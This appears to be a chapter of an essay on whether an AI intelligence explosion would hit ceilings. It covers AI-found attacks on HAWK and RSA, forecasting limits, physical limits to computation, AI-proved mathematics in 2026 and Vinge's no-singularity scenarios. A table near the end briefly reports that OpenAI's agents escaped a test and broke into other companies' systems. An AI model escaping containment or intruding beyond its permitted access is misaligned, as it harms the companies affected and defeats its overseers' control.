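In 2026, AI made progress in attacking two codes that rely on intractable problems. One was HAWK, a system for signing digital messages, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000 and with occasional guidance from one researcher.

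The attack lowered the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 2^26. One insight therefore helped as much as having about 67 million times more computing power. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the complete attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

The attack used a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker if anyone could find it efficiently. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough application of familiar tools. So a problem can look intractable because too few people have studied it. Green expects AI to find more weaknesses of this kind in public-key systems such as HAWK, which depend on a handful of neatly structured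 mathematical problems. He expects less progress against ordinary ciphers, because their designers deliberately make them messy.

The work needed to break HAWK still grows exponentially with key size. The attack roughly halves the exponent, so doubling the key size restores the original level of security. But larger keys make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

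RSA, a much older system, relies on the difficulty of finding two prime numbers when only their product is known. Researchers test it by trying to factor challenge numbers. In February 2020, a computation that would have taken a single processor core roughly 2,700 years set the record at 829 bits, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) records that Eric Lu broke it on 3 September 2026. His number had 862 bits, and sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one with 896. Both used AI coding agents, which adapted open-source software to run on graphics chips.

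These were engineering advances, and they did not change how quickly factoring gets harder as numbers get longer. By the usual formula for the method behind the 2020 record, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one. A 2,048-bit number, a common size for keys today, takes about a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one. Weis says many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. That is a serious problem for anyone still using them, but doubling the key length puts the attack far out of reach again. Only a better factoring method could change that, and neither record rules one out.

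### Chance and other minds

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that forecasts of political events contain a lot of "irreducible error", and that people's forecasts are already close to as accurate as this error allows. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams.

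Irreducible error is easiest to see in the way forecasters keep score. A common method, the Brier score, takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares it. Lower scores are better. Suppose that a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

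If an event has a 70% probability and the remaining uncertainty is chance, greater intelligence cannot improve on an expected Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who says 60% is ten percentage points out but can expect a score of 0.22, which is within 0.01 of the best possible.

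In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its benchmark, ForecastBench, on which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, scored 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Language models had already overtaken the public and were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, though the institute's range ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

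People still forecast better than the models in that comparison, but nothing in it suggested that the models had reached a limit. Even a tie would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because two forecasters at the limit would also tie. It would count against their claim if models passed the superforecasters and then kept improving by a wide margin. The scores alone cannot show how close any forecaster is to the limit, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

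People are also difficult to forecast because, unlike the weather, they can react to being predicted. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses each move by rolling a die will break even on average against any opponent, however intelligent. A government that suspects a rival of predicting its moves could similarly randomize them. A public forecast can also change the event it predicts. If a trusted machine announced that a bank was about to fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure.

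The best reply is that some outcomes seem random only because we lack information. A pollster who could ask every voter on the eve of an election would remove most of the uncertainty about the result without reasoning any better than other pollsters. A machine could gain in the same way by reading more sources than any person can.

### Facts that require experiments

Reasoning alone cannot supply a fact that the existing evidence doesn't settle. Suppose a thousand explanations of a disease fit the evidence equally well, and each experiment gives a yes or no. A researcher who tests the explanations one at a time will need about 500 experiments on average. A better researcher might design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations, and would need only ten, because 2^10 is 1,024.

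Intelligence saves about 490 experiments in this example, but even a perfect researcher needs the other ten. If each takes six weeks and the researcher runs them one after another, getting the answer takes more than a year. A well-equipped laboratory might plan all ten in advance and run them at the same time, but it would still have to wait six weeks.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described this kind of limit using the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence achieves when everything else stays the same. He compared intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots helps little if there are no planes left for them to fly. A task may also need data, permission from people and time for physical processes to run. Amodei also accepted that even very powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than is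 possible today.

Design can be a small part of the time it takes to develop a vaccine. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Given the same sequence, a superintelligent designer could have saved at most two days of those eleven months. Most of the rest went on manufacturing and testing, and in the main trial researchers had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease.

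Amodei drew a more hopeful lesson from the same vaccines. Regulators approved them much faster than usual, and he argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. More effective drugs do need smaller trials. If half of all patients recover without treatment, a trial needs about 770 patients, by the usual statistical standards, to detect a drug that raises the share to 60%, but only about 180 to detect one that raises it to 70%.

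More intelligence helps less when the outcome takes a long time to appear. If doctors want to know whether a cancer drug keeps patients alive for five years, they have to wait five years or find an early sign that reliably predicts survival. They would first have to check that sign against patients who had been followed for long enough. Old medical records might be enough to check it for a familiar type of drug, but probably not for a completely new one.

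Amodei expected AI to find ways around many of these obstacles, such as by inventing better laboratory methods. He guessed that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. This roughly tenfold acceleration would be extraordinary, but far smaller than the increase in the number of AI researchers that an intelligence explosion might produce.

Sometimes we don't know whether an answer is good. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Even within cryptography, some results are much easier to verify than others. Anyone with a suitable server can check the HAWK attack by running it. In the same project, Anthropic also used Claude to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Nobody can run that attack, because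 the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a million years at a billion billion messages a second. Claude found the improvement in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Unlike the AES attack, which is either right or wrong, a decision about which disease a laboratory should study may have no right answer, and its consequences may take decades to appear. But the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe is in current AI, and it could narrow if developers found better ways to train systems on slow or disputed feedback. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

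### Limits on knowledge and limits on advantage

Where there is a limit on what anyone can know, a machine's possible advantage over people depends on how far people are from that limit. If nobody can forecast the weather beyond 14 days and people already manage 10, a machine can gain at most 4 days on them. If people manage only 3, it can gain up to 11.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity*, despite its scepticism, grants that even a narrow advantage could let a machine dominate trading, if it predicted the stock market five seconds before its rivals. Gwern adds that small advantages accumulate. Suppose a trader makes equal, independent bets at even odds, with a 51% chance of winning each. The advantage hardly matters on a single bet, but after 10,000 bets the trader has about a 98% chance of being ahead. A machine could therefore take a great deal of people's money by predicting each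 price only slightly better than they do.

A small gain in accuracy can add up over many repeated decisions, but many important decisions are rarely repeated. A government deciding whether a rival is about to start a war may face that question only once, and having a 51% chance of being right instead of 50% would hardly help.

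## How far above the human level a ceiling could lie

On problems that do reward greater intelligence, machines can keep extending their lead over people until they reach a ceiling on intelligence itself. Such a ceiling must exist, because a mind needs matter and energy to run. Physicists can calculate how much computation a given amount of matter and energy allows, and that limit is so high that it would hardly restrain a singularity. Other ceilings could be much lower, but they are much harder to estimate.

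### What physics allows

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated that a computer must give off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat to erase one bit of information, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 1999) explains why this minimum exists. The laws of motion never destroy information, so a bit erased from a computer's memory has to go somewhere else, usually into the random movement of molecules, which is heat.

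Adding 3 and 5 and keeping only the answer erases information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. A computer that kept enough intermediate results to run every step backwards would erase nothing. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way. Landauer's limit therefore applies only to machines that erase information, as nearly all existing ones do.

Lloyd calculated a limit that reversible machines can't escape either. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* needs a time of at least *πħ*/2*E* to change from one distinguishable state to another, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant. A computer can therefore perform at most

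2*E* ÷ *πħ*

operations a second. Dividing the energy among many parts doesn't help, since a part with a tenth of the energy works at a tenth of the speed. By Einstein's *E* = *mc*², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, about as much as a 20-megaton bomb releases. A one-kilogram computer that used all of it could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and Lloyd warned that it might be impossible. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Even if every transistor did something useful at every tick, the chip would fall short of Lloyd's bound by a factor of more than 10^30.

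The speed of light limits how large a computer can be and still work as a unit. A signal needs at least 0.1 nanoseconds to cross a 3-centimetre chip and 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth. A person would barely notice the longer delay, but for a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, it would be like waiting almost twelve hours for a reply. The distant parts of a planet-sized mind running at that speed would therefore work largely independently, with only slow communication between them.

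### Today's chips and the brain

Chips can now do roughly 10^13 arithmetic operations per joule, according to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). If each operation erases about ten bits, Landauer's limit would allow about 3 × 10^19, or three million times as many.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10^15 operations a second, or 5 × 10^13 per joule. By this estimate, the brain is about five times as efficient as today's chips, but a machine at Landauer's limit could perform some 600,000 times as many operations as the brain on the same power.

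Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, though. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which one minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

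Engineers are unlikely to get near Landauer's limit with the present kind of chip. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much more energy-efficient conventional chips could become. A transistor that holds a bit at Landauer's minimum energy would make constant errors, so reliable ones need ten to a hundred times as much. Even multiplying two four-bit numbers requires switching at least 30 transistors, and perhaps 3,000. Chips also use a lot of energy charging the wires between transistors, and the energy per length of wire has barely fallen in one or two decades. Spacing the wires further apart would reduce this energy, but the chip has to stay compact because light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100.

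Putting all this together, Ho and colleagues estimated a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. That is about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips and nearly a hundred times that of the brain in the calculation above. The efficiency of graphics chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years. Further gains would require a different kind of hardware, such as reversible chips.

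### How much room software has

A software intelligence explosion wouldn't need better chips, so its ceiling depends on how much more efficient AI software can become. Forethought starts by comparing AI training with human learning. In March 2025, it assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, 100,000 times as many as a human lifetime of learning. If an operation is equally useful in both, software that learned as efficiently as a person would need 100,000 times less computation than GPT-6.

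The brain need not be the most efficient learner possible. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, much of what they read is poor teaching material, and they can share what they know only through language. Davidson and Houlden estimate that improvements of this sort could bring a further gain of between 10^4 and 10^10. Together with the first step, that makes 10^9 to 10^15, and Forethought takes the midpoint, 10^12. Adding better chips and more of them gives much larger totals:

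| Source of improvement | Possible gain in effective computing power |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 10^6 |
| More chips, powered by sunlight that reaches the Earth | 10^5 |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | 10^14 |
| All three, with energy from the Earth | 10^23 |
| All three, with energy from the whole Sun | 10^32 |

The software figure matters most for how far an explosion could go on existing chips, but it is the least certain of these. Davidson and Houlden got their range by asking various people to guess how large the gains beyond the brain might be. The first step is also uncertain. For example, if developers actually trained GPT-6 with 10^27 operations, the room left would shrink a hundredfold.

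Even so, a software ceiling near 10^12 would leave room for a long period of growth. GovAI estimated that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. A 10^12-fold gain is about 40 doublings, which would take 15 years at that pace, or 18 months if AI made research ten times faster.

However, a trillionfold gain in efficiency would not produce a trillionfold gain in ability. In the chess records that Thompson and colleagues collected, ten times the computing power added 242 rating points. If that held for twelve more tenfold increases, a program would gain about 2,900 points, more than the gap between most beginners and the world champion. For language models, with the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the same increase would cut the error in predicting the next word to a quarter of its present level. Both extrapolations run far beyond the data, and neither measures how much research a system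 can do, but they show how the limit on performance could be much closer than the limit on computation.

### Ceilings that could come first

An explosion might also stop long before it reaches any of these physical limits. Ord lists six places where the ascent could level off:

- *The limits of intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would face problems that reasoning can't solve, such as predicting a chaotic system far ahead.
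- *The limits of available resources.* With perfect hardware and software, a mind could still grow by using more matter and energy, but our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars.
- *The limits of the hardware type.* The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- *The limits of the algorithm type.* The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other program running on the same computer.
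- *The limits of training data.* Existing data leave out a lot of knowledge that people rarely put into words, or that depends on a particular setting, so a very intelligent system might have no way to learn certain skills.
- *The limits of the starting system.* The first AI in the chain might have some defect that its successors inherit and none of them can repair.

Resources beyond the solar system would arrive slowly. A civilisation that spread in every direction at the speed of light would occupy a volume that grows with the cube of time. After 1,000 years it would need another 260 years to double that volume, and after 10,000 years another 2,600. This growth has no fixed ceiling, but it is far from explosive because each doubling takes longer than the last.

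Ord points out that writers on intelligence explosions sometimes assume the process would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then reason about the result as if it were all-knowing or perfectly rational. If the process stopped at one of the lower ceilings, the final system might be very capable and still make serious mistakes. Two explosions could also end at different levels because their designers started from different systems.

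The lower ceilings are easier to get past. If neural networks level off, researchers can look for another type of algorithm, and if silicon levels off, they can try another material. A defect in the starting system would hold back only its own descendants, so another laboratory could start with a different design. These ceilings could end one explosion without preventing a later one. Only the ceilings that no change of method can raise are a serious problem for the claim that a singularity must happen *eventually*, but all six are a problem for the prediction that one will happen by 2030.

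### Whether the brain marks a ceiling

All of this assumes that minds much better than ours can exist. The human brain is the best general intelligence that evolution has produced, and evolution may have stopped there because further improvement would have brought little benefit.

Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* collects the biological evidence. The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's resting energy, and in newborns it uses 65%. Communication between cells accounts for 80% of the energy used in the human cortex. In species with larger brains, the cells are further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them, and the wiring takes up a larger share of the space. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40%, so doubling the speed would take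 about four times the energy.

Smaller cells would shorten the distances, and primates benefited from a version of this. Their neurons stay small even in species with larger brains, so people can fit about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms. A rodent with that many would need a 45-kilogram brain.

But neurons can't shrink much further. They produce signals by opening and closing valves called ion channels, which heat can also open at random. A large fibre has so many channels that one accidental opening doesn't matter, but in a fibre less than about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

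Simon Laughlin, one of the neuroscientists who calculated this, doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light. He thinks it more likely that each further investment in a brain brings less benefit. This would explain why evolution might stop increasing intelligence. If intelligence was so useful to our ancestors, natural selection should have kept increasing it until the benefit of a little more no longer outweighed the extra food and more dangerous births it required.

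That reasoning compares benefits with costs, so we can't use it to work out how much something with lower costs would benefit from greater intelligence. Suppose a brain of size *x* brings a benefit of 2√*x* and costs *cx*. Returns diminish at every size. The best size is 1/*c*², where the added benefit of a slightly larger brain equals its added cost. If *c* is 1, evolution stops at a size of 1. If *c* falls to 0.1, the best size is 100 and the benefit is ten times as large, even though the benefit curve hasn't changed.

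Evolution may also have stopped short of the most intelligent brain an animal could have. It favours whatever leaves more descendants, and an individual might do better by copying clever neighbours than by supporting a cleverer brain. Evolution also can't start again with a new design. A neurobiologist quoted in Scientific American likened its position to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. But the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look completely different and still use much the same basic circuits for tasks such as smell and navigation. Since separate lines of evolution arrived at these circuits, they may be close to the best that neurons can do.

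The birth canal doesn't limit the size of a machine, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million human brains. Signals in optical fibre travel about two million times as fast as those in the quickest nerves. If size, energy and slow signals are what limited the human brain, machines can far surpass it before they reach the same limits.

Machines would still meet these limits eventually. By 2004 the wires on a chip already accounted for about half of the energy it used for switching and moving data, and Ho and colleagues think the share has probably risen since. Very small transistors also become unreliable, like very thin nerve fibres. The biology is therefore good evidence that any physical mind meets diminishing returns, but weak evidence that machines would meet them near the human level.

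### Faster minds and different minds

A machine might surpass us by being faster and remembering more, or it might have thoughts that no human could follow. Vinge called a human-like mind that runs very fast *weakly* superhuman. A mind that thought a million times faster than ours could fit a thousand years of thinking into less than nine hours. He expected *strong* superhumanity to be a more profound change, though he admitted it was hard to say what it would be like. He doubted, for example, that a dog whose thoughts were enormously sped up would reach a single human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years.

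The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is no such gap above us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. The science fiction writer Greg Egan holds a similar view. Both draw on a basic result of computer science. Once a computer can perform a few simple operations, it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Egan suspects minds are similar, so a person with enough patience and a large enough notebook could come to understand whatever a superior being knew.

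On this view the dog is a poor analogy, because it falls below the threshold. It can't follow written instructions or use a notebook, so more time would only give it more thoughts of the same kind. Vinge partly conceded the point in the original version of his essay, adding that a dog's mind might be different if somebody "cleverly rewired" it first. The example shows that speed doesn't make up for every mental limitation, but it gives no reason to think that a second threshold lies above human beings.

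But universality guarantees less than Deutsch and Egan need. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out every step of an AI system's calculations, but at one step a second, they would need more than 30 million years to reproduce what a chip doing 10^15 operations a second does in one second. They also wouldn't necessarily understand the result, just as someone can follow a recipe in an unknown language by matching symbols without learning what the dish is. A notebook would extend the person's memory, but they could still see only one page at a time.

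Mathematicians get around this by compression. They name a complicated idea, learn how it behaves, and then use it as a single piece in the next argument. A person's ability to understand a long argument may depend on whether it breaks into manageable pieces.

Some short mathematical statements have only enormously long proofs. If a rule could calculate, from the length of any statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, a computer could settle whether the statement has a proof by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this in general, so any such rule must fail for some statements, whose shortest proofs are longer than it allows. A machine could find and check a proof that no person would live long enough to read, even if Deutsch is right that nothing in it is beyond human understanding.

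People's failures can't settle the dispute, because Deutsch can always reply that they needed more time. Vinge's view is equally hard to test, because if he is right, we are in the dog's position and can't describe what we are missing. But a singularity doesn't depend on the answer. A weakly superhuman mind could do centuries of research in days wherever the research needed no slow experiments. People might then fall further and further behind even if they could, in principle, understand all of its discoveries.

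### What AI proved in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced results that bear on whether the human level is a ceiling and whether people can follow machines beyond it.

An ordinary test with known answers would help little with the first question. Suppose a model attempted 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would take an expert about a day, and got 49 right within minutes.

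The model would be much faster than the experts, which fits Vinge's description of weak superhumanity. But the test couldn't show how far above the experts it was. People would have had to solve the problems to mark the answers, so none could be beyond human ability. A system slightly better than the experts and one a thousand times better would both score close to 50.

Open problems in mathematics don't have this defect, because a computer can check a proof that nobody has understood. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step. The day after he released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had accepted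 it.

Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so this result is much stronger evidence against a ceiling at the human level than the attack on HAWK, which experts had studied for only two years. In mathematics, at least, Good has won his 1962 bet against a ceiling below the level of gifted people.

It is still unclear how much of the proof Claude achieved alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* account in which Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude over months of work. Many of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October needed much less help, since most came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof also draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. No person knows all of that well, so broad memory and a great deal of fast searching might explain the success without any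 new kind of thought.

A similar doubt applies to the six papers OpenAI released on 4 December. They concern the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which implies that any space that can be continuously deformed into a four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases. OpenAI's model disproved this by constructing an "exotic" sphere for which no smooth match exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such sphere and the papers conclude there are infinitely many.

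There are two proofs. The one that Lean has checked uses monopoles, a tool borrowed from physics. The other follows a programme that human mathematicians had begun but nobody had completed. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) explains that this second proof relies on "lasagna modules", which Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The programme's inventors could recognise what the model had done with it. In this proof, the model seems to have taken a human approach further, as Deutsch would expect.

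The Riemann proof is a harder test of whether people can keep up. Alpöge released no readable version because written ones ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. The original Lean code had 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines five days later. If a proof can be shortened more than two-hundredfold in less than a week, its original length is a poor measure of how far it lies beyond human understanding.

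Rubinstein, a number theorist, has also used three AI systems to help write a guide in the style of classical mathematics. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. If mathematicians succeed, even with AI tutors, that will support Deutsch and Egan. If they still can't explain the proof after decades of work, Vinge's idea of strong superhumanity will look more plausible, though the difficulty might just be the proof's length.

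Even a complete explanation could be misleading. Torres describes a paper that examined another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, and found that the computer-checked proof did not match the written one, so a reader could have fully understood the written argument without learning why the theorem was true.

These results put a lower bound on the ceiling in mathematics, where a system can find out for certain whether it has succeeded. They give no upper bound, and they are weak evidence about work that is harder to check, such as designing new tests of AI systems, which models failed to do for METR. The ceiling for today's methods could therefore be far above the human level in mathematics and below it in work that is harder to check, at least until developers find a better way to train for such work.

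## Whether software, organisations and societies become too complex to improve

Machines far better than anyone can build may be physically possible. A system with enough parts can become so hard to understand that nobody can improve it without breaking something. Vinge returned to this possibility more often than any other when he imagined a future without a singularity.

### Vinge's worlds without a singularity

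In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that a singularity will happen if it can, but he first described how it might not happen. Chips would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing them. People would have very powerful hardware, but nothing would ever "wake up". This would probably seem like a golden age, but progress would have ended.

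Chip design software has coped better with growing complexity. Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, had about three million transistors, and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, far more than any team could arrange by hand. Clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s because of heat, not because the designs had become too complex.

Vinge (2005) considered the limits of software rather than chips in a talk at a USENIX computing conference. In a scenario he called "Legacy Software Forever", hardware and software settle into a lasting balance, perhaps because programmers cannot manage complexity above a certain limit. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software rises at most with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If each doubling of hardware effectiveness adds one unit of software effectiveness, a thousandfold improvement in hardware adds about 10 units and a millionfold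 improvement about 20. Physicists and materials scientists depend on software, so their work would flounder too, and hardware would then level off. Programmers would have to choose between digging through old code and reinventing it, as they do in his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*.

Vinge (2007) gives the fullest version of this argument in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk about what he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". He still thought a singularity was the most likely future, barring catastrophe. If it didn't happen, he thought a plausible reason would be that people never worked out how to "do the software". In that scenario, large software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Buyers would lose interest in faster chips that nobody could use properly, and manufacturers would slow down despite facing no physical barrier. A summary by the Long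 Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, mentions failed projects at the FBI, the American tax authority and air traffic control as early examples (*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*, 2007).

Vinge saw three long-term futures after such a stall:

- *A return to nuclear stand-off.* Environmental stress pushes countries back towards mutually assured destruction, one "bad afternoon" of nuclear war destroys civilisation, and the survivors dwindle to extinction.
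- *A golden age.* The population falls peacefully to about three billion, education spreads, and people live long enough to care about the distant future.
- *A wheel of time.* Disasters and recoveries follow one another, and the most valuable experts are archaeologists and people who can salvage old software.

Vinge found the third scenario much more plausible than the second. Only the first is certain to rule out a singularity for good. He thought it reasonable that even in the golden age humanity would become "something greater", perhaps after 20,000 or 50,000 years.

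### The symptoms in 2026

Vinge listed symptoms so that people could watch for them, and most of them have not appeared.

| Symptom on Vinge's list | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing software remains a job for software engineers | AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May |
| Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail, whatever they cost | Larger training runs have kept producing better models |
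| Attempts at total automation fail spectacularly | OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test and broken into other companies' systems |
| Demand for better chips dries up | AI companies are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined |
| Huge databases exist, but no software can exploit them properly | Language models learn from much of the text on the internet |
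| The promise of strong AI goes unfulfilled | Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis |

Only the third row nearly matches. Even there, Vinge's example was a bug that sends a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky, whereas OpenAI's agents were capable enough to get out.

The forecast failed largely because developers found a way to make powerful software without writing most of it. The program that trains a language model is short compared with an air traffic control system. Nearly all the complexity is in the model's billions of parameters, which the training program adjusts automatically. Vinge anticipated this approach in 2005, when he listed programming as "an exercise in training/teaching" among the signs of an approaching singularity. He also asked whether anyone should trust such software with people's lives, a question that is still unresolved.

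The older problem also remains. An AI system that writes code quickly can make software more complex as easily as it can simplify it, and the share of code that AI writes does not show which is happening. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks. In 2005 Vinge guessed that programmers would be able to prove mathematically that a program is correct only in extremely constrained applications. The 17-million-line Riemann proof shows that a computer can check something enormous, but only where success has an exact definition, and nobody has one for a good hospital records system.

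Vinge also chose 2040 as the setting for his scene in which elderly enthusiasts ask where the singularity went. Progress could still stall, but only at a much higher level than he imagined.

### Why coordination gets harder

Behind all these worries is some simple arithmetic. If any part of a system can affect any other, *n* parts have

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

possible links. Ten parts have 45 and 100 parts have 4,950, so ten times as many parts bring 110 times as many links. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, used the same formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late project can make it later.

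Suppose everyone in a team works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that keeping up with each colleague. Ten people each lose 4.5 hours, which leaves the team 355 hours for other work. This total peaks at 820 hours with about 40 people. It falls to 630 with 60 people and to zero with 81, when keeping up with colleagues takes everyone's whole week.

Real organisations avoid this by limiting who has to talk to whom. If 100 people form ten groups of ten, each group has 45 internal links, or 450 in all. If only the ten group leaders deal with other groups, the links between them add another 45. The total is 495, a tenth of the earlier number, which leaves the team about 3,500 hours a week for other work. Engineers do the same when they divide a program into modules that exchange information only through a few agreed channels.

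A strict hierarchy needs even fewer links. If everyone except the person at the top reports to exactly one other person, 100 people need only 99 links. If each manager has ten subordinates, the sixth level below the top has room for a million people. The number of links grows no faster than the number of people, so the formula alone does not impose a ceiling.

But hierarchies also slow communication, and managers who see only summaries miss details. Modules help only if most problems stay inside one module. A better phone battery may change the phone's weight, shape and temperature, so the people responsible for each have to talk to one another. Complexity is therefore a much more serious limit on work that can't be divided than on work that splits up neatly.

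### Tainter's theory of collapse

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter applied similar reasoning to whole civilisations. He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, specialists, rules and layers of control. They tend to adopt the most effective and least resource-intensive solutions first, so each further addition takes more resources for the benefit it brings. Eventually, in his account, the additions use more resources than they return. The society then has little in reserve when the next crisis comes, and many of its members would be better off with something simpler. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of political and social complexity, over no more than a few decades.

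For example, suppose a society with *c* units of complexity gets a benefit of 20√*c* at a cost of *c*. The surplus is largest at 100 units, where the benefit is 200 and the cost is 100. If new problems keep forcing the society to add complexity, the surplus falls to 75 at 225 units and to zero at 400. If a new source of energy then doubles the benefit, the surplus peaks at 400 units and doesn't reach zero until 1,600. Tainter's theory allows for this, and part of his remedy for modern societies in *Sustainability of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1995) is to develop more energy to support problem solving.

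His evidence came from many fields. For example, he compared patent applications with the number of scientists and technical staff from 1870 to 1950, and studied the productivity of American health care from 1930 to 1982. His figures for the British Admiralty extend a famous example from the historian C. Northcote Parkinson. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of large warships in the navy fell from 62 to 20, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569.

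Tainter then examined three collapses in detail: the Western Roman Empire, the Maya of the southern lowlands and the Chaco society of the American Southwest. Rome is the clearest case. Conquest paid for itself while Rome had rich neighbours to plunder, but later the empire had to support its army and administration from ordinary harvests. Emperors stretched their budgets by putting less silver in the coins.

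Tainter's theory depends on the returns on complexity becoming negative, but most of the modern evidence shows only that they fall. An extra scientist or doctor achieves less than the one before, as Bloom and colleagues later found for research, but may still contribute more than they cost. Industrial societies have become both more complex and richer since Tainter wrote. Complexity also has no agreed unit, so it is hard to tell in advance when a society has too much of it, and too easy to decide afterwards that it did.

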